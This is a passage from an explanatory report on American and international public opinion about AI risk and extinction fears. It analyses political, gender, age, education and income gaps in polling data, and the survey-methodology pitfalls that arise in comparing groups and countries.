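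Supporters of rapid AI development seem to have more influence among Republican leaders than among the party's voters. Only 18% of Republicans put innovation before safety. But critics of rapid development haven't won over Trump's most loyal supporters either, since MAGA Republicans liked AI slightly more than other Republicans did. Conservatives under 40 may be even more divided, if the Heartland and Rasmussen poll is accurate. It found that over half of them would let AI control public policy.

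### Divisions on the left

The left is also divided, more over which of AI's harms deserve attention than over whether AI is harmful. Some critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, including discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Such talk may also help companies by making their products sound powerful. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of extinction are marketing their products, while about half said the leaders believe their own warnings.

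Others on the left fear extinction itself. The two groups can support the same laws, but a rule that only limited the most powerful future systems would do little for someone whose employer uses a biased hiring program today. YouGov's 61% shows that the fear has become common among liberals. It doesn't show that they think extinction matters more than present harms, since the figure would include liberals who worry about everything AI does.

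There is also a left-wing case for fast development, based on cheaper medicine and less drudgery, but few voters support it. Only 10% of Democrats put innovation first. People who see a danger don't always want a halt. In the Politico poll, at least 12% of Harris voters and at least 16% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not back a pause. These minimums come from subtracting the share who backed a pause from the share who saw the risk.

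### Outside the United States

Political ideology may affect attitudes toward AI differently in countries where no leader like Trump has associated it with one side, but there is very little evidence on how ideology affects fear of extinction outside the United States. The closest evidence is from the seven-country survey by Hiromitsu and colleagues, in which conservatives were only very slightly less supportive of principles that included a duty not to end humanity. The survey measured what people think we owe the future and did not measure fear of AI.

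Britain would be a good place to test whether people fear AI more when they distrust the party in power, because Labour has governed there since 2024. If they do, fear should have grown faster among Conservatives than among Labour voters, the reverse of the American pattern. If it grew faster on the left in both countries, the cause is more likely to be something liberals and Labour voters share, such as concern about inequality or dislike of large technology companies. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in September 2026. The same month, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, but that question is about likelihood, so the answers aren't directly comparable with the American figures on concern.

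## Gender, age and education gaps in perceived risk from AI

American women worry more than American men about AI's effects on everyday life, but polls don't clearly show that they are more afraid of human extinction. Young adults used to worry less than older people about AI in daily life but have largely caught up. Even when they worried less about daily life, they were the age group most afraid that AI would end humanity. Graduates worry more than other people on some questions and less on others.

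Many people fear for human survival without expecting AI to make their own lives worse. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so at least a fifth had the first worry without the second.

### Women and men

The table compares men's and women's answers in four surveys. The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen adults in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) covers expectations for the next 20 years. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) each surveyed about 1,100 members of an opt-in panel.

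| Answer | Survey | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 73% | 87% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 49% | 61% |
| AI will be bad for society | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 36% | 43% |
| AI will be good for society | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 22% | 11% |
| AI will be bad for society | YouGov, spring 2026 | 40% | 50% |
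| AI will be good for society | YouGov, spring 2026 | 39% | 23% |
| Feel negative about AI | YouGov, August 2025 | 35% | 43% |
| Feel positive about AI | YouGov, August 2025 | 34% | 16% |

In the Pew and YouGov surveys, men and women differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears about it. Men were twice as likely as women to tell Pew that AI would be good for society, but only seven percentage points less likely to say it would be bad. Women were slightly more likely to be unsure. The difference in hope remains when unsure respondents are excluded, with 25% of men and 13% of women expecting AI to be good for society.

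The gender gap doesn't seem to have changed much recently. In August 2025, men were 18 points more likely than women to feel positive about AI. The following spring, they were 16 points more likely to expect AI to have good effects on society, although these figures come from different questions.

Even with the 14-point difference in concern, women would make up only about 54% of the concerned people in a group with equal numbers of men and women.

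The gender gap is harder to find in answers about extinction. In August 2025 YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 17% of women and 16% of men picked robots or AI. In Randle and Eckersley's four-country survey, women thought extinction from any cause slightly less likely than men did. Both surveys measured likelihood, so women could still worry more than men about a danger they consider no more likely. In spring 2026, 27% of women and 19% of men told YouGov that advances in AI made them feel scared, but they could have been scared of something other than extinction, such as faked videos.

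### What 8% of the variation means

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The researchers tried to predict each person's average rating from twelve personal characteristics together, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI.

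All twelve characteristics together explained 8% of the variation in concern. Using them to predict a participant's score, instead of guessing the group average, would make the typical error only about 4% smaller. Even 8% is probably too high, because twelve random variables would be expected to explain about 3% of the variation in a sample this small. Adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 5%.

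Only being a woman and being spiritual had statistically significant and non-negligible effects on concern. Women seem to have scored about a quarter of a point higher than otherwise similar men. If the standard deviation of scores was about one point, a randomly chosen woman would be more concerned than a similar man about 57% of the time. Age and education had no significant effect.

The researchers also looked at each problem separately and reported only correlations above 0.15. Women were more concerned than men about autonomous weapons and about AI making society more unequal. Both correlations were 0.17, so gender accounted for about 3% of the variation in each. Superintelligence, the problem closest to extinction, ranked thirteenth of the 16. Concern about it correlated with spirituality (0.20), but any correlation with gender fell below the reporting cutoff. With about 400 participants,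 the study could have missed a weak relationship.

Clearer Thinking's study used a small sample from an online recruitment platform, so the Quinnipiac poll is better evidence of the size of the national gender gap. But the study also compared men and women who were similar in other ways, and the results suggest that differences in income, education, politics and religion don't fully account for the gap.

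### Are women more averse to risk?

A risk-averse person will give up some possible gain to avoid a possible loss. If a man and a woman both think AI is as likely to improve their lives as to damage them, but she is more risk-averse, she will like the prospect less. In experiments with money, women choose safer gambles somewhat more often than men on average, though the difference varies with the task and many women take more risks than many men.

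None of the surveys in the table measured risk aversion, but one result raises doubts about whether it fully explains the gender gap. If women worried more because they disliked risk in general, the gap should be easy to see for superintelligence, where the possible loss is greatest, but Clearer Thinking found no noticeable gap there.

The other result comes from Quinnipiac's question about what people would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most people wanted both the AI and a human, but 17% of women and 10% of men wanted to rely only on a human. Someone who only wanted to avoid a wrong diagnosis would have reason to involve the AI. Women who refused it may value human judgement for its own sake, or may not have believed that the AI was more accurate.

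Researchers could test risk aversion properly by having the same people choose between gambles and rate the risk from AI. If the gap between men's and women's ratings were smaller among people who made similar choices, risk aversion would likely be part of the explanation.

### Jobs, use and trust

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Women were also more likely than men to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall (74% to 65%).

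However, job worries can explain only part of the gap in expected harm. Quinnipiac found that 58% of women and 68% of men had jobs, so about 23% of all women and 16% of all men were worried about their own jobs. That is a seven-point difference, while women were 12 points more likely than men to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If worrying about a job raised someone's chance of expecting harm by 30 points, the seven-point difference would account for only about two of the 12 points. Women were also 17 points more likely than men to expect AI to do more harm than good in health care, where most people are patients, not employees.

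Women use AI less than men. In June 2025, YouGov found that 31% of men and 20% of women had used AI to draft or proofread writing, and 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding. Quinnipiac found a smaller difference at work, where 36% of employed men and 28% of employed women used AI. That is about 24% of all men and 16% of all women, including those without jobs. Even if using AI at work made people 20 points less likely to expect harm, this difference in use would explain less than two points of the gender gap.

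Many frequent users of AI still worry about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI. Women's existing distrust of AI may also be why they use it less.

Men and women differ in how far they trust AI itself. In spring 2026, 53% of men and 42% of women told YouGov that they trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. The difference is much smaller for the institutions behind AI:

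| Answer, March 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 76% | 77% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 72% | 75% |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 49% | 45% |

Distrust of companies and government can't explain why women worry more than men about AI. Distrust of AI's answers is closely related to the gap but is a weak explanation of it, because someone who doubts what a chatbot tells them and expects AI to do harm may just have a low opinion of AI. We would still need to explain why more women have that opinion.

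### The white male effect

Risk researchers have found a similar pattern with other dangers and call it the white male effect. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the risk from hazards such as nuclear waste and street drugs. White men consistently gave lower ratings than white women and people of other races. Much of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who saw very little risk in anything. On average, this group was richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than other people.

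Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people dismiss risks when taking them seriously would threaten activities that give their group status. A man who is proud of working in industry might resist the idea that industry is dangerous. By the same reasoning, men might resist the idea that AI is dangerous, since they hold most of the prominent jobs in technology.

The gender part of this pattern seems to hold for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of men and 12% of women were not concerned about it. Among the remaining respondents, 44% of men and 51% of women were very concerned, a difference that could be due to chance. So a minority of unconcerned men could account for most of the gender gap, as in Flynn's survey.

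White men do not seem to be less negative about AI than Black Americans. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48% of white people expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 39% of Hispanic people and 30% of Black people. For white men to be less negative than Black people, about two thirds of white women would have to be negative, a gap of more than 35 points between white men and white women. That is hard to believe, because the gap between all men and all women was ten points. The Black sample had only about 140 people, but an 18-point gap between Black and white Americans is too large to put down to chance.

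Trust in authorities doesn't explain the gender gap well either, since men are about as dissatisfied as women with how businesses and the government handle AI. The white male effect may describe how a group of unworried men can create such a gap, but its original explanation would need changes to apply to AI.

### Young adults' growing worry

In June 2026, Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30 (55%, up from 31% in 2021) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The 2021 question began with a description of AI that later versions left out, so part of the early change may come from wording (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the recent rise doesn't depend on the 2021 figure.

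| Age | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Young adults are still less concerned than people aged 65 and over, but the gap shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four points in 2026.

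Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows an even sharper change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, compared with 39% of all adults in 2026. The share of young adults who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

A March 2026 NBC News poll found that young voters had a low opinion of AI. AI's net favourability, the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one, was −44 among voters aged 18 to 34, −41 among women aged 18 to 49, and +2 among men over 50 (reprinted in Greek Courier, 2026).

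The NBC figures also imply that young men, not just young women, had a clearly negative view of AI. Voters aged 18 to 34 averaged −44. If half of them were men, and those men were evenly divided about AI, the women would have needed a score of −88 to produce that average, but women aged 18 to 49 averaged −41.

Quinnipiac's results for the same month look quite different. The table gives answers by generation, from Gen Z (born 1997 to 2008) to the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945). The last column covers only people with jobs.

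| Generation | Concerned about AI | More harm than good in daily life | Expect fewer jobs | Concerned about own job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 78% | 55% | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials | 81% | 52% | 71% | 34% |
| Gen X | 79% | 57% | 67% | 25% |
| Baby Boomers | 82% | 58% | 66% | 35% |
| Silent Generation | 72% | 48% | 57% | not reported |

Gen Z was no more concerned about AI than the three generations before it, and about as likely as they were to expect harm in daily life. The difference from the NBC poll may come from the questions. A student who finds AI annoying and thinks it makes essays worthless can have a very unfavourable view of it without feeling anxious. An older person who hardly uses AI might have a neutral view but say they are concerned because of the news.

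YouGov's spring 2026 results fit that explanation. When YouGov asked people to select all the words that described their feelings about AI, 39% of under-30s and 53% of people aged 65 and over chose "concerned". Among under-30s, 22% chose "excited", compared with 5% of the older group.

### Jobs or extinction?

Young people's growing worry about AI in daily life seems to have a lot to do with work. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew's four age groups ranked in the same order on change in concern and change in expected job losses. Adults under 30 had the largest rise in both, followed by those aged 30 to 49, those 65 and over, and those aged 50 to 64. With only four groups, the order could match by chance about one time in 24, and something else may have caused both changes.

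People aged 65 and over were the most concerned about AI but the least likely to expect fewer jobs, so expected job losses don't explain their concern. Most of them have retired and may worry more about scams, privacy or their grandchildren.

Gen Z is more pessimistic about the job market than about their current jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 26% of those with a job feared their job would become obsolete. Someone who works in a café while studying accounting may expect AI to replace accountants but not café workers. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 22% of employed people were worried about their current job, while 35% of people who had not retired were worried about their future career.

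Young people are the most pessimistic about jobs in some surveys, but not all. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job cuts. The Quinnipiac and Pew surveys deserve more weight because they use probability samples, and opt-in panels such as the one CBS used are especially unreliable for young adults. In a YouGov (2026) survey, also in May, young adults were more likely than older ones to think AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

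In YouGov's April 2023 poll, people under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A few months later, Pew found the reverse for AI in daily life, with 42% of the younger group and 61% of the older group mainly concerned. The age group most afraid of extinction was therefore among the least worried about AI in everyday life, so job fears that grew later can't have caused the original age gap in fear of extinction.

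A tendency to agree with survey questions doesn't easily explain the age gap either. If young people had said they were concerned about everything, they should also have reported more concern about nuclear weapons and world war, but YouGov found no age difference for those.

In 2023, 30% of under-30s told YouGov that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. Young people have more years ahead in which to see a catastrophe, which could make them take distant dangers more seriously, but this question covered the same ten years for everyone. Billet and colleagues likewise found that younger Americans generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs.

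Younger people's greater fear of AI may be part of a wider fear about the future. In August 2025, 21% of under-30s and 11% of people aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was among the most likely causes of human extinction. The younger group was also more likely to name climate change (49% versus 26%).

It is unclear whether young people's fear of extinction has grown along with their worry about daily life. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 45% in YouGov's survey three years later. But under-30s are about a fifth of adults, so a ten-point rise among them would add only two points to the national figure and could easily go unnoticed.

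### Education

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that more educated Americans were more likely to expect AI to harm important human abilities. Its July 2025 survey asked how AI would affect traits such as social intelligence, willingness to think deeply, ability to act independently and sense of purpose by 2035. The centre considered this result striking because educated people are usually more hopeful about new technology.

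In most of the other evidence, graduates view AI more favourably than non-graduates do. The first six rows of the table come from Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll and the last three from YouGov's survey that spring.

| Answer | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI | 86% | 77% |
| Excited about AI | 43% | 31% |
| More harm than good in my daily life | 51% | 58% |
| Fewer jobs | 73% | 68% |
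| Concerned about my own job | 30% | 30% |
| Use AI at work | 50% | 22% |
| Good for society | 42% | 25% |
| Bad for society | 40% | 48% |
| Scared | 18% | 26% |

Graduates were both more concerned and more excited than non-graduates. Almost the same share of each group was very concerned (39% and 38%), and the difference in concern came from people who were only somewhat concerned. Someone who follows AI news closely may find more in it both to admire and to worry about.

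Elon may have gotten a different result because it asked about human abilities. A lawyer can expect AI to improve medicine and save hours of work each week, but still fear that young lawyers will never learn to reason through a difficult case. Graduates have worked for years at learning to think and write, so they have reason to care about those abilities. Half of employed graduates also use AI at work, where they can see whether it weakens those skills.

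Experts, however, were less pessimistic than the public about several of the same abilities, including creative thinking, curiosity and decision-making, when the centre asked them identical questions six months earlier. If education alone made people expect AI to damage the mind, experts should have been the most pessimistic. They may be less so because they know more about AI's benefits or have careers that depend on it.

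There is much less evidence on how education affects fear of extinction. Randle and Eckersley found no significant difference by education in how likely people thought extinction was. Clearer Thinking found no noticeable relationship between education and concern about superintelligence.

### Income, use and knowledge

Graduates earn more, so differences by education may partly reflect income. In the Quinnipiac poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in the two middle income groups and 41% in households earning over $200,000.

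Income differences could explain part of the education gap. Suppose 15% of graduates were in the lowest income group and 15% in the highest, while 45% of people without degrees were in the lowest and 4% in the highest. Income alone would then make graduates about three percentage points less likely to expect harm. The actual difference was seven points, so under these assumptions income would explain less than half of it.

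In a 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably, while 60% of women without a college degree viewed it unfavourably. The second group is defined by both gender and education, and its members probably have below-average incomes, so these figures can't be used to tell whether gender, education or income matters most.

A degree often leads to a better-paid job in which people use AI, and that experience may make them more hopeful about the technology. Comparing graduates and non-graduates with the same income and AI use would therefore leave out part of education's effect. Such a comparison is useful for testing whether education has a direct effect, but not for measuring its total effect.

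Among employed people, 62% of those in the richest households used AI at work, compared with 11% of those in the poorest. A manager whose AI assistant writes reports clearly benefits from it, while a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to set shifts may not benefit at all. Their different views of AI could reflect what it does for each of them and have little to do with education.

Survey results are mixed on whether people who say they know more about AI are more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of all respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But Clearer Thinking found no relationship between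 self-rated knowledge and overall concern.

Some people may prefer strong answers, and so say both that they know "a great deal" about AI and that they are "very concerned". Self-rated knowledge is also a poor measure of actual knowledge, and Rutgers University found a gap between the two. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that people with degrees or high incomes, and younger people, especially younger men, rated their knowledge of AI more highly. If knowledge made people more afraid, men should be more worried than women, since they claim to know more.

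Clearer Thinking also tested whether more information makes people more concerned. It gave a random half of its participants a one-sentence definition of each problem and the other half a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4 among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people would worry much more if they had heard the basic arguments, though a few paragraphs are far less than a university education.

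### Outside the United States

British women are also more negative about AI than British men. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April. Among women, 18% agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 44% disagreed. Among all respondents, 24% agreed and 39% disagreed, so if half the sample were women, about 30% of men agreed and 34% disagreed. As in the American surveys by Pew and YouGov, the gender gap is slightly larger for hope than for worry.

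"Positive for humanity" could refer to extinction, but also to medicine, art or jobs. On two narrower statements, 41% of women disagreed that AI would improve their lives and 34% disagreed that it was positive for the UK. Women were slightly more negative about AI's effect on humanity than about its effect on their own lives.

The best evidence on perceived extinction risk from outside the United States is Randle and Eckersley's 2013 four-country survey. The youngest adults were about twice as likely as the oldest to give extinction at least an even chance. This age difference predates today's chatbots and doesn't depend on fear of AI. All four countries are rich and English-speaking, so the same gaps may not exist in India or Nigeria, where men and women may differ much more in education and internet access.

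### Who would let AI take charge?

Some surveys in this section include questions about giving AI authority over people, which come closer to AI rule than their other questions, but none covers whether a machine successor would be acceptable. Although many young adults dislike AI, they are more open than older people to giving it authority. In spring 2026, 38% of under-30s trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over. So did 27% of men and 20% of women, and 22% of graduates and 24% of non-graduates.

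Quinnipiac asked whether people would accept a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule.

| Group | Willing to have an AI supervisor |
|---|---|
| Men | 15% |
| Women | 14% |
| Gen Z | 18% |
| Millennials | 19% |
| Gen X | 12% |
| Baby Boomers | 13% |
| Silent Generation | 7% |
| Degree | 12% |
| No degree | 16% |

Men and women gave nearly the same answer here, although they differed widely in how worried they were about AI. Worry about AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone would accept its authority, at least at work. Someone who fears AI might still take a job under it because they need the money, and someone enthusiastic about AI might want to direct it but not work under it.

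The age difference also depends on what AI would control. In Gen Z, 69% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 24% supported it, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. In the Heartland and Rasmussen poll, 35% of voters under 40 would let an AI command the world's largest militaries. That is a far greater power than selecting targets, so the result is harder to take at face value. Respondents were told this would mean fewer deaths in war, which may explain why more people agreed.

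## Whether answers from different groups can be compared

A difference between two groups' answers shows a difference in attitude only if both groups understood the question and used the answer scale in the same way, and both had an attitude to report. This applies to groups within a country, such as believers and nonbelievers, as well as to countries.

### Same views, different answers

Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the question. Some people agree readily, some prefer the middle of a scale, and others prefer its ends.

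Suppose people in three countries hold the same views on the statement "It would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity." In each country, 40% strongly disagree (1 on a five-point scale), 30% disagree (2), 20% are neutral (3) and 10% agree (4). People in country A answer as they think, so their average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.0. In country B, where disagreeing seems rude, half the people at each point answer one step closer to "strongly agree", which raises the average to 2.5. In country C, half the people choose the midpoint whatever they think, and the average is also 2.5.

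With 1,000 respondents in each country, the margin of error on the gap between A and B would be about 0.09 points, so a half-point gap would look like overwhelming evidence of a difference in attitude. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error and make this mistaken conclusion look better supported.

Researchers can expose the habit in country B by adding a statement with the opposite meaning, such as "It would be unacceptable for machines to replace humanity", and reversing its scores.

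| Country | Original statement | Reversed statement | Average of both | Agree with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people answer as they think | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| B: half move a step towards agreement | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 20% |
| C: half choose the midpoint | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

Averaging the answers to the two statements nearly removes the false gap between A and B. It doesn't help with C, because choosing the midpoint affects both answers in the same way. The percentages are also misleading because they make B appear to have twice as many supporters of replacement as A, and C half as many.

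### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People often judge themselves against those around them. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in 2002. A woman who goes to church once a month might call herself very religious in Sweden but not in Nigeria. Self-ratings can therefore make countries look more alike than they are. The same could happen with worry about AI if people who say they are "very worried" mean they worry more than their friends.

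Answers are easier to compare when questions ask about specific behaviour, such as how often someone prays. Researchers can also describe an invented person and ask everyone to rate how worried that person is. If people in one country consistently rate the same person half a point higher than people elsewhere do, they are probably using the scale differently.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in each group compared. To test it, researchers usually assume that several questions reflect one underlying attitude, and that a person's answer to each is:

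answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that the intercept is the answer we would expect from someone with an average attitude. Each level of invariance adds a condition to the previous level.

| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can compare |
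|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the attitude is related to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average attitudes |
| Strict | The amount of random error | Averages and the spread of raw scores |

Ikari and colleagues found that animism predicts concern for robots differently in Japan and the United States, a comparison that requires metric invariance. Diana and colleagues compared average Japanese and Dutch attitudes, which requires scalar invariance.

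In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch tested a six-question scale of support for military AI in nine countries. They required equal loadings across countries, then equal intercepts as well, and measured how much each step worsened the model's fit on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and a drop of more than 0.01 counts as meaningful. The first step lowered the index by 0.002 and the second by another 0.015. They could therefore compare what predicts support in each country, but had to treat the national averages as approximate.

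Scales often reach metric but not scalar invariance across groups, which means researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other variables but not the groups' average scores. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* reports this result for Turkish and English speakers. Some researchers compare groups without testing for invariance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found German participants 0.56 points more positive about AI than Serbian ones, but its authors warn of this limitation.

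Questions can pass the test even when groups differ in response style. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, and all the questions have similar loadings, the shift will look like a real difference in attitude. Researchers also can't run the test on a single question, and most of the evidence on extinction and machine successors comes from single questions.

Some researchers think comparisons can still be valid after a failed test, while others warn that the failure can distort averages, rankings and correlations. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) examined one set of rankings by reanalysing a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries. It used alignment, a method that estimates national averages while allowing some differences in loadings and intercepts. The method worked for only two of the scale's four parts.

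Although 62 countries changed rank, most of the movement came from dropping the other two parts. Alignment itself moved 36 countries, and the median change was one place. So a failed test is a good reason to ignore small differences in rank, but not necessarily to doubt that the top countries differ from the bottom ones. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers political attitudes in 155 countries, similarly recommends using some of its national figures to rank countries, not as exact measurements.

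### What happens in translation

Even a careful translation can make a statement easier or harder to agree with. In the English questionnaire for *Beyond Killer Robots*, unchecked AI "could pose existential threats to humanity", but in the German version it *will* pose an existential threat ("wird … darstellen"). The German statement about unemployment is also stronger. The table compares average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

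| Statement about AI | German wording | UK | Germany | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We risk losing control over our lives | Equivalent | 5.34 | 5.05 | 0.29 |
| Parties will manipulate voters more successfully | Equivalent | 5.28 | 5.11 | 0.17 |
| Existential threats to humanity | "Will" instead of "could" | 5.60 | 5.03 | 0.57 |
| Widespread unemployment | "Will" instead of "is likely to" | 5.36 | 4.49 | 0.87 |

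The average gap is 0.23 points for the equivalent statements and 0.72 for the others. Germans may really be less worried about jobs and extinction, but the wording could explain much of the gap.

Some words have no exact equivalent in other languages. The Chinese word for robot, *jiqiren*, literally means "machine person", and the usual word for a chatbot contains it. A Chinese respondent asked about robots may therefore think of software, while an American imagines a metal body. In Japanese, *zetsumetsu* is the usual word for the extinction of a species, while *metsubō* can mean the end of humanity or the fall of a state. A translator who chose *metsubō* would make it easier for respondents to think of a collapse with survivors.

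The word "religious" is especially hard to translate into Japanese. *Shūkyō*, the standard translation of "religion", suggests an organised faith with a doctrine, so people who take part in temple rites may say they have no religion.

Even surveys in the same language can be hard to compare if they describe AI differently. In early 2023, the pollster Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities used a different description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Its survey also offered more answer options and used a different kind of sample, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

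Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by back-translation, in which a second translator puts it back into the original language so that they can look for changes. In *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) back-translated a Japanese version of a scale of attitudes to AI, then surveyed 3,689 people. They still had to drop one question because answers to it were only weakly related to the attitude it was meant to measure (a low factor loading). Back-translation can catch an error such as "will" in place of "could", but it can't show what people imagine when they read *jiqiren*, the Chinese word for "robot".

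Language can also affect answers within a country. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared different language versions of a questionnaire within each of six countries. None reached scalar invariance, although Canada, China and India came close.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Suppose researchers in two countries measure religiosity and acceptance of a machine successor on scales from 1 to 5. In the first country, each extra point of religiosity goes with 0.3 points less acceptance, perhaps because believers think only humans are made in God's image. In the second, each extra point goes with 0.3 points more acceptance, perhaps because believers think machines have a spirit.

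| Religiosity | Acceptance in country 1 | Acceptance in country 2 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If the samples are the same size and religiosity is distributed in the same way in both, the pooled effect is zero. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that religion makes no difference, although it matters in both countries. If the second sample were twice as large, the pooled effect would be (−0.3 + 2 × 0.3)/3 = +0.1, so the result depends on how many people the researchers interviewed in each country.

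Real effects also vary between countries. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), the survey that Yang and Ma reanalysed, found that religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average. Religiosity was linked to higher trust in Muslim countries such as Turkey and Bangladesh, although many earlier studies in rich Western countries had linked it to lower trust.

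The same factor can also have opposite effects in different groups that span countries. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) grouped people in 24 countries by their values. In one mostly secular group, people who relied less on religious authority were more likely to think AI is good for humanity. There were signs of the reverse in a group with high trust in institutions.

### Countries and individuals

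The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring differences between individuals from the averages of their groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. Immigrants to the United States were less likely to be literate than people born there, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants had settled where literacy was already high.

The same could happen with attitudes to machine successors. Suppose 20% of people in one country are religious and 80% in another. In the first, acceptance averages 2.5 among religious people and 2.4 among everyone else. In the second, it averages 1.8 and 1.7. The more religious country is less accepting overall (an average of 1.78, compared with 2.42), although religious people are slightly more accepting than non-religious people in both countries.

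*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of a person's own religion from those of their country's main religion. The study used multilevel models, which estimate both sets of effects at the same time, to analyse surveys from 28 countries in which people rated the likely effects of climate change from 0 to 10.

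People who attended religious services more than once a month rated the danger to their own country 0.27 points lower than people who never attended. People in countries where Buddhism, Hinduism or another Eastern religion predominates rated it 0.55 points higher than people in mainly Christian countries, whatever their own religion. When the model took country differences into account, Buddhists scored only 0.17 points above people with no religion, which could be chance. These results therefore do not show that being Buddhist makes people worry more.

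The researchers also let the effect of attendance differ between countries. It was strongly negative in the United States and Australia, but close to zero or slightly positive in the Buddhist-majority countries. An American study would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of attendance in Japan or Taiwan.

Religious affiliation had no significant effect on average on how much danger people saw, apparently because opposite effects cancelled out. In poorer countries, religious people saw more danger than nonreligious people, while in richer ones Christians and Muslims saw less. For Orthodox Christians, the effect reversed at a national income of about $16,300 per person.

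Saunders and colleagues studied few countries with an Eastern religious majority and none with a Muslim majority. Those few countries have much in common besides religion, so something else could explain the 0.55-point difference. Differences between countries made up only 3% to 4% of the variation that the main models left unexplained, so answers varied far more among people in the same country than between national averages.

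One recommendation is to include at least 25 countries when estimating effects at the national level. Most of the robot studies included far fewer. A comparison of Japan with the United States has only one country on each side, however many people take part, so any of the hundreds of differences between the two countries could explain a difference in their answers.

### Left, right, liberal and conservative

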